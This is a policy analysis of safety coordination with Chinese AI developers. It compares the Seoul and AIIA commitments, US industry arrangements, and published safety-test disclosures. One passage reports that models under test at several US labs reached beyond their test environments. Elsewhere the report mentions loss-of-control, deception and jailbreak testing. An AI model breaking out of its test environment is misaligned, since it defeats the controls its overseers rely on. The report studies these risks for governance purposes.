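# Engaging Chinese AI companies in safety coordination

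## The companies, the forms of coordination and the claim that China is harder

Safety coordination between AI companies is joint action to reduce the risks of advanced AI. It can include sharing information, making common promises, warning each other of incidents, testing models in comparable ways or limiting the pace of development. It concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose systems at or near the highest capability available at the time. Companies in the United States and China build most of them. A model that gave serious help with a cyberattack, or that people could no longer reliably correct or stop, would be a danger in both countries wherever it was developed.

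US companies have started to coordinate with one another. Many people who work on AI governance expect bringing in Chinese companies to be harder, for reasons ranging from secrecy to export law.

### The Chinese developers

Nine companies matter most. Four of them are large internet platforms for which AI is one business among several. Alibaba, an e-commerce and cloud-computing group, makes the Qwen models. *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025), a Stanford HAI policy brief on Chinese open models, reports that developers all over the world use them. Baidu runs China's best-known search engine. It long kept its models closed but later released some of its flagships with open weights, which means it publishes the trained parameters so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. ByteDance owns TikTok and runs the Doubao chatbot. Tencent runs WeChat, the messaging and payment app, and develops the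 Hunyuan models.

The other five began as start-ups with a model as their main product. DeepSeek, from Hangzhou, became famous in early 2025 with R1, a reasoning model (one that works through a problem in steps before it answers). R1's capability and efficiency surprised investors so much that the chip maker Nvidia had the largest one-day loss in market value of any company in US stock market history. Moonshot AI makes the Kimi models. Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai abroad, makes the GLM models and has trained a version of one on Huawei chips instead of Nvidia chips. MiniMax makes language models and video generators, and StepFun concentrates on models that handle text, images and sound.

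Whether a company is a platform or a start-up roughly indicates what it has to lose. A platform has shops, payments or advertising, all of which could be hurt by a dispute with a regulator at home or abroad, while a start-up has its model and its investors. DeepSeek no longer fits either category well. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) write in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* that it is now partly state-owned and has no conventional business model. Their report is a set of notes by analysts, most of whom had attended the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that July.

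### Five forms of coordination

The possible forms differ in how much a company gives up by taking part.

Companies give up the least when they share test methods, since they can explain how they look for a dangerous capability without revealing what they found. In April 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit funded by the leading US developers, began a series of technical reports on frontier safety frameworks. These are published policies in which companies state which dangerous capabilities they test for, the thresholds at which they act and what they do then.

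Making a shared promise commits a company to somewhat more, because outsiders can hold it to the text. The promise constrains the company little, though, until somebody checks whether it is kept. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, companies from several countries made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul commitments. Seventeen Chinese companies signed their own set, the AIIA commitments, that December.

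An incident warning is more awkward because a company has to tell its competitors that something went wrong or that its model has a weakness. The Forum's members agreed in March 2025 to share information about threats and vulnerabilities, and the Forum published a progress update in February 2026.

Comparable tests before release require access to unreleased models. There is no clear case on record of the same tests being run across competing companies early enough to affect a release. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, but those models were already in public use. VentureBeat reported that reasoning models generally held up well against jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards), and Anthropic remarked that no single team could think of every useful test. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has also let outside groups test early versions of its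 own models before launch. For GPT-5, those tests covered long autonomous tasks, deception, laboratory planning and offensive hacking.

Pacing, the most demanding form, means slowing the improvement of frontier models so that safeguards can keep up. Companies that do it lose money and market position, and so far it has only been proposed. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks* recounts that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay in September 2026 calling for a slowdown, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported his call for stronger safeguards. An agreement between competitors to hold back a product also raises antitrust questions. Anthropic suggested a limited government waiver for safety talks, but OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, thought that OpenAI, Anthropic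 and Google could work together on safety without one.

Much of this list has a Chinese counterpart. Researchers in Beijing and a co-lead from Cambridge wrote the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), whose listed experts and contributors include staff of Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Tencent and MiniMax as well as foreign specialists. The report calls for comparable safety evaluations, ways to verify commitments and shared incident reporting, and adds joint work on agents, open models and capacity building. Its five areas for joint action do not include slowing development. The report also states that it represents no institution's position, so an employee's name is evidence that there was contact with the company, but not that the company consented.

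### How US companies coordinate

Coordination among US companies exists but is limited. All of it is voluntary, most of it is recent, and the companies write most of the terms themselves.

The Frontier Model Forum is the oldest part. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Frontier Model Forum announced the entry of Amazon and Meta in May 2024. Those six were still the membership in the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report* (2025), where the members' representatives include the heads of policy or global affairs at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. All six companies are American, although nothing in the criteria in the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page turns on nationality. A candidate has to

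- show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale;
- acknowledge publicly that such models pose risks to public safety and society, and publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing them;
- show that its safety reviews can delay or suspend a release;
- support safety research, including evaluations by third parties;
- take part in the Forum's work and help to pay for it for at least three years.

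A Chinese company that wanted to join would therefore meet demands for disclosure before it met any question of politics.

The most prominent common promise is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 ("super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI). Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it. Only four of these belong to the Forum, and two Forum members, Amazon and Microsoft, did not sign. The two-page accord sets out four layers of control, listed in Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. First, a company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep them from breaking into other systems. Second, an internal team should check that this monitoring works. Third, an independent outside auditor should check it again. Fourth, an independent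 committee of the board should receive all the findings and make sure the company fixes any problems they reveal. The clause about breaking into other systems follows disclosures by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta of cases in which models under test had reached beyond their test environments.

The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced any means of enforcing it. It had no timetable until 3 December 2026, when officials and the companies agreed on the first dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards in place,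 and it "will aim to" have its board committee meet.

The companies' pledges go further on the third part. In September 2026 Amodei pledged to admit embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside the company with access like an employee's, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic acted first, and its *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced such access for a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly on the level of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions about risks and incidents, but it can demand narrow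 redactions. METR can object to those publicly without revealing what they cover.

Other evaluators get less access than METR, which is in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers. SecureBio, which reviews the company's work on chemical and biological weapons, is in the lowest and needs approval before it publishes. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic will pay for the work of its first named evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, and already runs a joint business group with it. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess.

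Two people who knew of the talks told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, The Indian Express). Anthropic disputed that this described all its discussions, and OpenAI denied that it wanted to approve the full text of reports. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that the agreements fall short of employee-level access. He also noted that OpenAI tied the agreements to the White House accord without mentioning Altman's stronger pledge.

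Two other arrangements are looser still. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a government review of certain frontier models before release, which is also voluntary (PPC Land, 2026). OpenAI confirmed in mid-September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reports that the three companies modelled the body on the self-regulatory organisation that oversees US brokers, and hoped to launch it without government oversight by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

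So the standard for comparing Chinese companies is low. A US developer in good standing belongs to a forum, has signed two pages of unenforceable commitments and may give a few outsiders access on terms it negotiated. Asking a Chinese company for binding inspection is asking for more than US companies have granted each other.

### Who matters in China

China has no single body that corresponds to the UK's AI Security Institute. Several institutions with overlapping tasks share the work:

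- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates online content and public generative AI services. Developers must file a model with it before they can legally launch the model in China.
- The commerce ministry administers export controls, which decide what technology a Chinese company may send abroad.
- The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a state research institute that works on technical standards and serves as the secretariat of the AI Industry Alliance.
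- The AI Industry Alliance is the industry body that published the AIIA commitments.
- TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, wrote China's AI Safety Governance Framework.
- The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a network of institutions that acts as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes.
- Concordia AI, an organisation in Beijing, studies AI safety in China, tests models and convenes international meetings.
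- The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institution with government support, trains its own InternLM models and runs OpenCompass, a platform for testing other developers' models.

Only the first two can forbid a company anything. The others matter because they write the standards, run the tests or know the people.

### The word *anquan*

The word *anquan* (安全) is central to nearly every document from these institutions. It means both "safety" and "security", and it appears in the Chinese terms for workplace safety, cybersecurity and national security. A translator has to pick one English word, which hides the range of the original. A Chinese text on "AI safety" may be about AI helping people make bioweapons, leaks of personal data, or what a chatbot tells its users about Taiwan.

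Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which analyses Chinese media and political language, uses the AIIA commitments as an example. Their English version refers to "AI safety and security" and to red-teaming, which means putting hostile or tricky questions to a model to see whether it misbehaves. A Western reader will think of tests for dangerous capabilities. The CAC standards that took effect in November 2025 also require red-teaming, with a bank of at least 2,000 questions that the developer updates every month. These standards list 31 risks. Some would be familiar anywhere, but the first on the list are violations of "core socialist values", including "undermining national unity". Sample questions written partly by a body that helped draft the standards put the democratisation of Taiwan under that heading. Ten of the 17 companies that signed the commitments had contributed to the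 standards, and Colville concludes that the standards are probably a fair guide to what the signatories meant.

That inference is plausible but uncertain, because a company can run political tests for its regulator and dangerous-capability tests for its own reasons. Colville also cites two scholars at the Carnegie Endowment who read the documents differently. Matt Sheehan thinks the official use of the term has begun to include international concerns about existential risk. Scott Singer saw a "strong similarity" between the AIIA commitments and foreign thinking about catastrophic risk.

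Evidence from 2026 suggests that the meaning of *anquan* has widened unevenly. Xi Jinping told the Shanghai conference in July that countries must refine measures "to forestall loss of control". MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo that collects only encouraging statements, opens with that line. The World Internet Conference text defines catastrophic risk in terms of loss of control, deception and self-replication, much as a Western laboratory might. Yet contacts close to the regulators told Graylin and colleagues that *anquan* in practice still means security and control of information. Attention to biological, chemical or nuclear misuse was thin, and loss of control was largely absent from the companies' priorities.

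A reader may mistake a censorship rule for a safeguard against catastrophe, or dismiss a real safeguard as censorship. Readers can usually tell the two apart by the risks a document lists, or by the test questions if someone has published them, but not by the title alone.

### The claim that China is harder

The claim that Chinese companies are harder to coordinate with than US ones consists of five premises. Any of them could be true while the others were false, and each would call for a different remedy. For instance, changing US export law would not address what a Chinese company chooses to publish.

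1. Less is public. Chinese companies, on this premise, tell outsiders less than US companies do about which dangerous capabilities they test for, what they find and what they do about it. One reason might be that they generally treat safety as a matter of compliance, as Graylin and colleagues heard in Shanghai. A company that tests in order to satisfy a regulator can send its results to the regulator and stop there.

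2. Chinese companies are less free to promise. The state licenses their services, owns part of some of them and can restrict what they send abroad, so a manager who wants to make a commitment to a foreign company may lack the authority to do it. The China Media Project sees in the Party's goals for AI "serious constraints on individual Chinese enterprises and scientists".

3. Foreign law and mutual distrust block contact. The US government keeps lists of foreign companies that it regards as security risks. The best known is the Commerce Department's Entity List, which names organisations to which nobody may export controlled items without a licence. Removal from such lists was the most frequent request that the Shanghai visitors heard from Chinese contacts, who also doubted that the United States would honour an agreement.

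4. Companies that are behind gain less from restraint. If the leader and a follower slow down together, the leader keeps its lead and the follower gives up its chance to catch up. To the extent that Chinese models trail US ones, the same pause would cost a Chinese company more. Several people in Shanghai made a related point about testing, which is that developers short of computing power are likelier to cut corners on it.

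5. Promises are harder to check. No Chinese company is known to have given outsiders the kind of access that METR has at Anthropic. The Shanghai AI Laboratory may be the country's most capable evaluator, but it also builds models of its own, and there is little public evidence that it can demand to see a competitor's model before release.

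## Finding out what Chinese companies have promised and whether they kept it

Checking a promise requires its exact wording and the names of the companies that made it. For Chinese AI companies, there are four sets of voluntary promises to check. The Seoul commitments of May 2024 are international. The other three are domestic: the AIIA commitments of December 2024, a revised version led by CAICT in July 2025, and separate commitments from early 2026 on AI agents (systems that use other software to carry out multi-step tasks).

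### The Seoul commitments

The Seoul commitments contain the strictest promises that Chinese companies have made about dangerous models. In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) count twenty signatories, only three of which are Chinese (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, another Beijing developer). Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign at the summit itself, according to Singer (2025) in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*. MiniMax and 01.AI joined later. The organisers had approached other Chinese companies before the summit, so Singer does not attribute the low turnout to a lack of interest alone.

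Each signatory commits to assess a model's risks before deploying it and, where appropriate, before and during training. It commits to set thresholds, the levels of severe risk it would consider intolerable unless reduced, and to set out in advance what it will do if a model reaches one. If it cannot bring the risk back below the threshold, it undertakes "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, also lists red-teaming and protecting model weights among the duties. Signatories had to publish their frameworks for severe risks before the Paris summit of February 2025.

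That last duty is the easiest to check, because it has a deadline and produces a document. Zhang and colleagues found that none of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework. Five of the other seventeen signatories had not published one either. The Chinese record is worse, but three companies are too few to support much of a conclusion about the country.

The evidence on Zhipu conflicts. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, rated eight developers in November 2025. Its *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) lists Zhipu (as Z.ai) as having a published framework with "implementation in progress". The institute based some of its ratings on what companies told it in a survey, and Zhipu was one of only three companies out of seven to answer the survey for the July edition, according to its *Indicator FLI AI Safety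 Index Survey Engagement* (2025). Zhipu may have described a framework to the institute that it never posted in full, or posted something that Zhang and colleagues do not count as a framework. The right entry for Zhipu is "disputed" until somebody can point to a dated document.

The institute did not rate MiniMax or 01.AI, so nothing contradicts Zhang and colleagues' finding about those two. It lists DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud as not having signed.

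### The AIIA commitments

The Chinese industry's own promises cover many more companies. Seventeen signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) in the first round, including all three Chinese signatories of the Seoul text. An English reader could easily miss some of them because the translated list uses registered company names instead of brands. "Beijing DeepQuest AI" is DeepSeek, "Shanghai Xiyu" is MiniMax and "Beijing Zero One Everything" is 01.AI. ByteDance is listed as its cloud business, Volcano Engine.

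The list includes seven of the nine main Chinese developers, all but Moonshot AI and StepFun. It also includes Huawei, Ant Group, the speech-recognition company iFlytek, the image-recognition companies SenseTime and Megvii, and two state telecommunications groups. A commitment that has to suit both telecommunications groups and DeepSeek is unlikely to be very specific about frontier models.

The six commitments are:

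1. Organisation. The company names a leader responsible for AI safety, sets up a team to assess risks, defines "realistic safety risk baselines" and takes appropriate measures when it releases open models.
2. Testing. It red-teams models before it releases or updates them. For large models it gives priority to general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and to performance in fields such as industry, healthcare, finance and law.
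3. Data. It looks for poisoned training data (material planted to corrupt a model), encrypts operational data and controls access to users' files.
4. Infrastructure. It monitors the hardware and software on which its systems run, simulates attacks on them and prepares a response to incidents.
5. Transparency. It discloses its safety measures and tells the public about a model's capabilities, limits and risks, for instance in the model's documentation or the service agreement.
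6. Research. It studies the risks of new applications, including "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots, and shares the findings.

These promises have more official weight than a US trade association could give them, because CAICT belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which also guides the alliance. Singer points out that an earlier pledge from the alliance's working groups, in 2019 and 2020, formed the basis for China's binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A vague voluntary duty may therefore later become a legal one.

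### The revision of July 2025 and the agent commitments

CAICT presented the China AI Security and Safety Commitments Framework at the Shanghai conference on 26 July 2025, together with Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and another research institute. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 published the full text in Chinese and English in *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (2025). The first five commitments are almost the same as before, the sixth is different, and the seventh is new.

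Under the new sixth commitment, companies are to strengthen their assessment of how people could abuse AI "in frontier fields" and prevent abuse in high-risk scenarios. Zhang and colleagues see this as "a possible nod to preventing catastrophic misuse". It covers misuse slightly better than the December text did, though it mentions no weapon or kind of attack. Coverage of loss of control is slightly worse, because the revision dropped the December wording on uncontrollable elements in agents and robots, which was the closest the original came to the subject.

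The seventh commitment is to international cooperation. Companies are to take part in global dialogues on AI safety and share experience and best practice in identifying, assessing and reducing risks. It also covers public education and skills training, which a company could do without meeting a foreign competitor. The commitment is still useful to anyone who wants such a meeting, because a Chinese manager can cite a state-backed text as a reason to accept.

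Less is known about the agent commitments. AI Safety in China, the newsletter of Concordia AI, reports that the alliance led the commitments and that 13 Chinese companies signed them in early February 2026, but it does not name the companies or describe what they promised. Soon afterwards, OpenClaw, an open-source agent, spread quickly through Chinese companies and local governments, and China's cybersecurity emergency team warned that it could delete emails or production data after misreading an instruction. The alliance then advised organisations to monitor agents in real time and shut them down when they behaved abnormally. This guidance was for users, however, and does not show what the 13 companies had promised as developers or operators.

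### What the Chinese text leaves out

Singer thinks the Seoul commitments directly inspired the AIIA commitments. The two texts are similar on internal organisation, red-teaming and public information, but much less similar on what a company does when a test goes badly.

| Subject | Seoul commitments | AIIA commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Assess risks before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training | Red-team before release or update, with priority for general abilities and performance in commercial and public-service fields |
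| Thresholds | Set levels at which severe risk would be intolerable | Set "realistic safety risk baselines" |
| Halting | Do not develop or deploy if safeguards cannot keep risk below the threshold | Nothing |
| Outside testing | Take outside evaluations into account, as appropriate | Nothing specific |
| Publication | Publish a framework before February 2025 | Disclose safety measures, capabilities, limits and risks, with no date |
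| Security of weights | Protect model weights | Protect data and infrastructure, with no mention of weights |

The Seoul duties to halt and to protect weights have no Chinese counterpart. Neither does the duty to consider outside evaluations, but it is worded so loosely in the Seoul text that its absence matters little. Thresholds have only a nominal counterpart, the "baseline". A company could keep its promise by setting a maximum share of forbidden answers that a chatbot may give. Nothing says that the baseline has to concern severe harm or that the company has to act when a model crosses it.

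The July 2025 revision did not fill any of these gaps. It kept the word "baselines" and added no duty to stop.

The omission of weights is partly excusable because a developer that publishes its weights no longer needs to guard them against theft. But it still needs to guard them before release, especially while it is deciding whether the model is safe to release. The Chinese text also goes further than the Seoul text in places. Singer notes its fuller requirements for data and infrastructure, and what it says about open models.

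Singer suggests that the red lines are missing because the government wanted to show that it welcomed AI after a crackdown on technology companies had hurt the economy, and red lines could have looked like too much regulation. If that is right, the government did not object to red lines in principle, and its reluctance could fade as official concern about the risks grows. The World Internet Conference report of November 2026 offers some sign of this. For harms that may be widespread and hard to reverse, it recommends dangerous-capability tests before deployment, thresholds set in advance, and ways to roll a model back or shut it down. Staff of at least seven of the companies that signed the AIIA commitments, including Huawei and Ant Group, contributed to the report, but they did not commit their employers to it.

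### The dispute over follow-through

Elmgren, Singer and Guest are doubtful in AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. They argue that compliance will be a key test of how seriously China takes safety, and observe that no Chinese signatory of the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them. They also call DeepSeek "conspicuously absent" from the July 2025 framework, which they treat as a second round of the Chinese commitments.

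The point about Seoul holds, though Zhipu's case is uncertain. The point about DeepSeek is weaker, because there may have been no second round of signing. The July framework may instead have been a plan for the alliance's next stage of work, which companies had not yet been asked to sign. If so, DeepSeek's missing signature would mean nothing.

There is evidence for both readings. The framework's preamble names members of CnAISDA as its initiators, not companies, and CAICT said at the launch that it would put the text into practice together with the companies that had signed. CAICT later counted 22 signatories of the original commitments in its research report on AI safety governance, *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), which gives no separate number for the framework. Zhang and colleagues, however, write that five companies outside the first seventeen signed the updated text. That also makes 22, so the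 two sources are probably describing the same five newcomers and differ only on which text those companies signed. On balance, DeepSeek's absence is poor evidence that it backed away from anything.

What the companies did afterwards matters more. In July 2025, seven months after the first signatures, 18 companies disclosed how they were carrying out the commitments. CAICT counts 43 practices under the six headings, or between two and three for each company, and has put them on a public website. They include

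- how companies organise their safety teams;
- how they manage risk;
- the baselines they have set;
- how they conduct red-teaming;
- how they respond to emergencies.

The signatories did take some action after signing, but their disclosures are still weak evidence on catastrophic risk. CAICT's summary does not name the 18 companies, and it mentions no test results or conditions for withholding a model. A description of a red-teaming method may be describing tests for political content, which the Chinese regulator also requires.

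The examples elsewhere in CAICT's report support the same conclusion. CAICT cites Alibaba to show how a company sets its bottom lines, and Alibaba's compliance points are personal information, content, model security and intellectual property. It cites OpenAI's Preparedness Framework to show how a company sets criteria for frontier risks. Its examples of testing models for deception come from Anthropic, OpenAI and other foreign groups. Chinese companies appear often in the chapters on ordinary security. For example, Tencent has a tool that checks 30 AI software components for vulnerabilities, and iFlytek audits its code and runs attacks against its own interfaces. CAICT knows the Chinese industry better than almost anyone and had good reason to present it well, so it would probably have used a good Chinese example of a frontier threshold if it had one.

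CAICT does not claim to have checked the disclosures. It writes that future testing could ensure that they are true and that the measures work.

### How US companies did on their own promises

The White House obtained similar promises from US companies, and researchers have measured how well the companies kept them. Seven companies made these commitments in July 2023, eight more followed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. According to the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the companies intended the commitments to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues.

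Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each quoted from the text. They searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024 and gave the company one point for each indicator those publications showed it had met.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, each with at least 60%. Scores were lowest for security of model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero.

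These numbers measure only what companies disclosed. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company may protect its weights well and have good reasons to keep quiet about it, and that the signatories had promised public reporting under only one of the eight commitments. Outsiders face the same difficulty in judging Chinese companies, so it would be unfair to read Alibaba's silence as a broken promise while reading Nvidia's as prudence.

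The AIIA commitments are closer in content to the White House text than to Seoul's. None of the 30 indicators concerns a threshold or a duty to halt. Unlike the Chinese companies, the US companies promised to allow red-teaming by outsiders, share information with one another and protect weights. The Chinese arrangement did better on follow-up. Wang and colleagues criticise the White House for creating no follow-up mechanism, and recommend that companies report after six months on what they have done for each commitment. The Chinese companies' July 2025 disclosures came after about seven months and covered all six headings. But the companies chose which 43 practices to present, and nobody knows how many duties went unmentioned, so the count doesn't measure how well they kept their commitments.

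The US figures are nearly two years old, and the situation has changed since. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. But Zhang and colleagues report that in February 2026 Anthropic removed from its own policy the commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. Anthropic had published the first policy of this kind in 2023. Chinese companies will probably cite this removal if foreign companies ask them to promise a halt.

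On the available record, US and Chinese companies differ more in what they promised, and in how much outsiders can find out, than in whether they kept their voluntary promises.

### A Chinese template with thresholds

A Chinese company that wanted to publish thresholds could base them on a Chinese document instead of a US one. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI released a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025 as a model for developers. It covers cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control, much the same dangers as TC260's non-binding governance framework.

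The template has two kinds of threshold. A yellow line is an early warning. When a model approaches it, the developer adds protection and oversight before continuing. A red line marks unacceptable risk, and crossing it can lead the developer to restrict further development or public release. In biology, a model crosses one red line if it makes it easier to acquire and spread harmful agents. The developer tests for this with standard question sets such as WMDP-Bio, which covers knowledge relevant to biological weapons, and LAB-Bench, which covers practical laboratory skills.

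The developer starts assessing a model before training, predicting its abilities from scaling laws, which describe how performance changes with a model's size, data and computing power. It then tests the model before release and monitors it afterwards. A company that did all this would meet the Seoul duties on assessment and thresholds. It would come close to meeting the one on halting, but under the template crossing a red line "can" trigger restrictions, whereas a Seoul signatory promises to stop.

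Nobody has shown that a company has adopted the template. Zhang and colleagues propose it for developers to use but name none that has. They also cite a review of more than 40 policy documents from the two countries, which concluded that Chinese laboratories acknowledge the practice of testing for dangerous capabilities but have not adopted it systematically. This is partly why they want Chinese regulators to require such policies. The Shanghai AI Laboratory could apply the template to its own models, but that would not bind DeepSeek or Alibaba.

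The template is still useful to an outside company, because a request to publish thresholds "in the format of the Shanghai framework" is harder to dismiss as foreign than a request to publish something like OpenAI's framework.

### Scoring a promise

The method of Wang and colleagues works for Chinese companies with one change. They give a zero both to a company that has published nothing and to one that claims to have acted but offers no document. That difference matters in China, so it is worth using three values ("documented", "claimed" and "undisclosed") instead of two. Scoring then takes five steps.

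1. Text. Copy out the exact duty from the official version, in Chinese if there is one, with its date. Score each duty separately.
2. Signatory. Find the registered company that signed, and check that it belongs to the group that trains the model.
3. Threshold. Write down the result or event that would oblige the company to act. If the text has none, record that; do not supply one from a similar document.
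4. Evidence. Look for something the company itself has published that shows it did what it promised. Note the date and the models concerned. Treat a third party's statement as a claim until the document turns up.
5. Consequence. Record what follows if the company breaks the promise, and who could make it follow.

Zhipu is a good case to try, because it signed both texts and the evidence about it is mixed. Its Seoul commitment to publish a framework is clearly worded and had a deadline of February 2025. The signatory is also clear, provided the researcher knows that Zhipu and Z.ai are the same company. The Seoul text requires Zhipu to define thresholds, but these are undisclosed unless the framework can be found. The evidence counts as claimed, because the Future of Life Institute reports a published framework and Zhang and colleagues report none. Even if the institute is right, its rating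 dates from nine months after the deadline, so it does not establish that Zhipu published on time. There is no penalty for default, and the other seven companies on the list of defaulters faced none.

The text and signatory are again clear for Zhipu's AIIA duty to set safety baselines, since Beijing Zhipu Huazhang Technology is on the list, but the duty contains no threshold that would require Zhipu to act. The entries on CAICT's website would show whether Zhipu was among the 18 companies of July 2025, and therefore whether it has disclosed a baseline. The text again specifies no consequence, although CAICT's ministry could turn the duty into a rule.

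Zhipu could remove most of the uncertainty by supplying the framework, its publication date, the models it covers and the test result at which Zhipu would hold a model back. Zhipu has answered an outside survey about its safety work before, so it is reasonable to ask.

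## Reading what the companies publish about their own safety work

A test result for a named model is better evidence than a promise, because outsiders can check it against the model. Chinese companies publish few such results. The exact number depends on what one counts, and some companies have been franker about their models' misbehaviour than one would expect from the totals.

### The SemiAnalysis count

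The largest count comes from SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California. In October 2026 it reported on 857 models that the nine main Chinese developers had released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. According to *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), on the news site Arab 48, the researchers recorded each model's release date and licence, and whether its weights were available. They then searched model cards (the documents that describe a model to its users), release notes and technical reports for safety results.

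SemiAnalysis counted a result only if it was for a named model and gave a figure or a substantive finding. It did not count a company's bare statement that it had tested a model or trained it to be safe. According to The Indian Express, the qualifying subjects included harmful output, toxicity, privacy, refusals, resistance to jailbreaks and dangerous capabilities. A toxicity score counted as much as a test of whether a model would help with bioweapons.

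Of the releases, 31 (3.6%) had a qualifying result, and nine of those (1.1% of all releases) had one by launch. The researchers found no safety disclosure for 813 releases (95%). The developers of the remaining 13 had presumably published something about safety that fell short of a result.

In 22 of the 31 cases, people could use the model before they could read the result. This matters most for open models. A company can withdraw a model from its own service if a later test goes badly, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

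### What the denominator does

The 857 releases average about 95 per company, or roughly one every three weeks since the start of 2021. No company trains new frontier models that often, so most of these releases must be smaller sizes, specialised editions and updates. SemiAnalysis did not extend a main model's result to its other versions.

Suppose a company releases a flagship model and nineteen smaller versions, but publishes thorough tests of only the flagship. Its disclosure rate is 5% if we count every model it released, and 100% if we count only flagships.

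The rule is strict for good reason, because a smaller or retrained version can behave differently from the main model. But it makes the percentage sensitive to how many versions a company issues. If the 857 releases formed families of five, and each of the 31 results belonged to a different family, about 18% of families would have a result. With families of ten, it would be 36%. These illustrative figures are generous, because several results may belong to the same family, but even so, most families would have no result.

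Excluding research models changes the share much less. SemiAnalysis classed 116 of the releases as research models and 741 as products. Even if all 31 results belonged to products, the share for products alone would be only 4.2%.

SemiAnalysis itself warned against ranking the companies on safety by their percentages, because the companies name and divide their versions differently. The total also pools nearly six years, so it could hide a recent improvement.

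Safety reporting looks better when counted by company. Concordia AI published the 2026 edition of *State of AI Safety in China* in July. The report is said to have found that five of ten leading developers reported safety results with at least one release in the past year, though this figure is second-hand and deserves some caution. It is compatible with the 3.6% figure because the five companies could have reported results for one model each while releasing dozens of others without any. The two figures also cover different periods and numbers of companies.

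Counting by company has the opposite fault from counting by release, because a company that published one toxicity score in a year gets the same credit as a company that tested everything. It would be better to count each company's most capable model at the time and note whether the results came out before launch. SemiAnalysis comes close to this with its finding that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published dangerous-capability tests covering cyberattacks, biology and loss of control. This finding is more useful than the 3.6% figure for anyone interested in catastrophic risk, because the number of small variants cannot affect it and a single counterexample would refute it.

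The SemiAnalysis review shows that Chinese companies publish little, but it has no comparable figures for US developers, so it doesn't show how much less Chinese companies publish than their US competitors. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports or system cards for some of their major launches, so they would probably do better on flagship models. It is unclear how they would do on a count that included every small or specialised version. Blockport's *US-China AI Gap Narrows; Safety Benchmarks Lag* reports a finding from Stanford's AI Index that most frontier developers, wherever they are based, do not publish comparable results for safety, fairness, security or factuality. Claude Opus 4.5 was the only model with reported results on more than two of the responsible-AI benchmarks that the Index tracked.

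### Undisclosed does not mean untested

Baptista notes at the top of his Reuters report, *Selon un rapport, les développeurs chinois d'IA ne publient les résultats*, that the SemiAnalysis review assessed what companies disclosed publicly, not whether they had tested their models internally.

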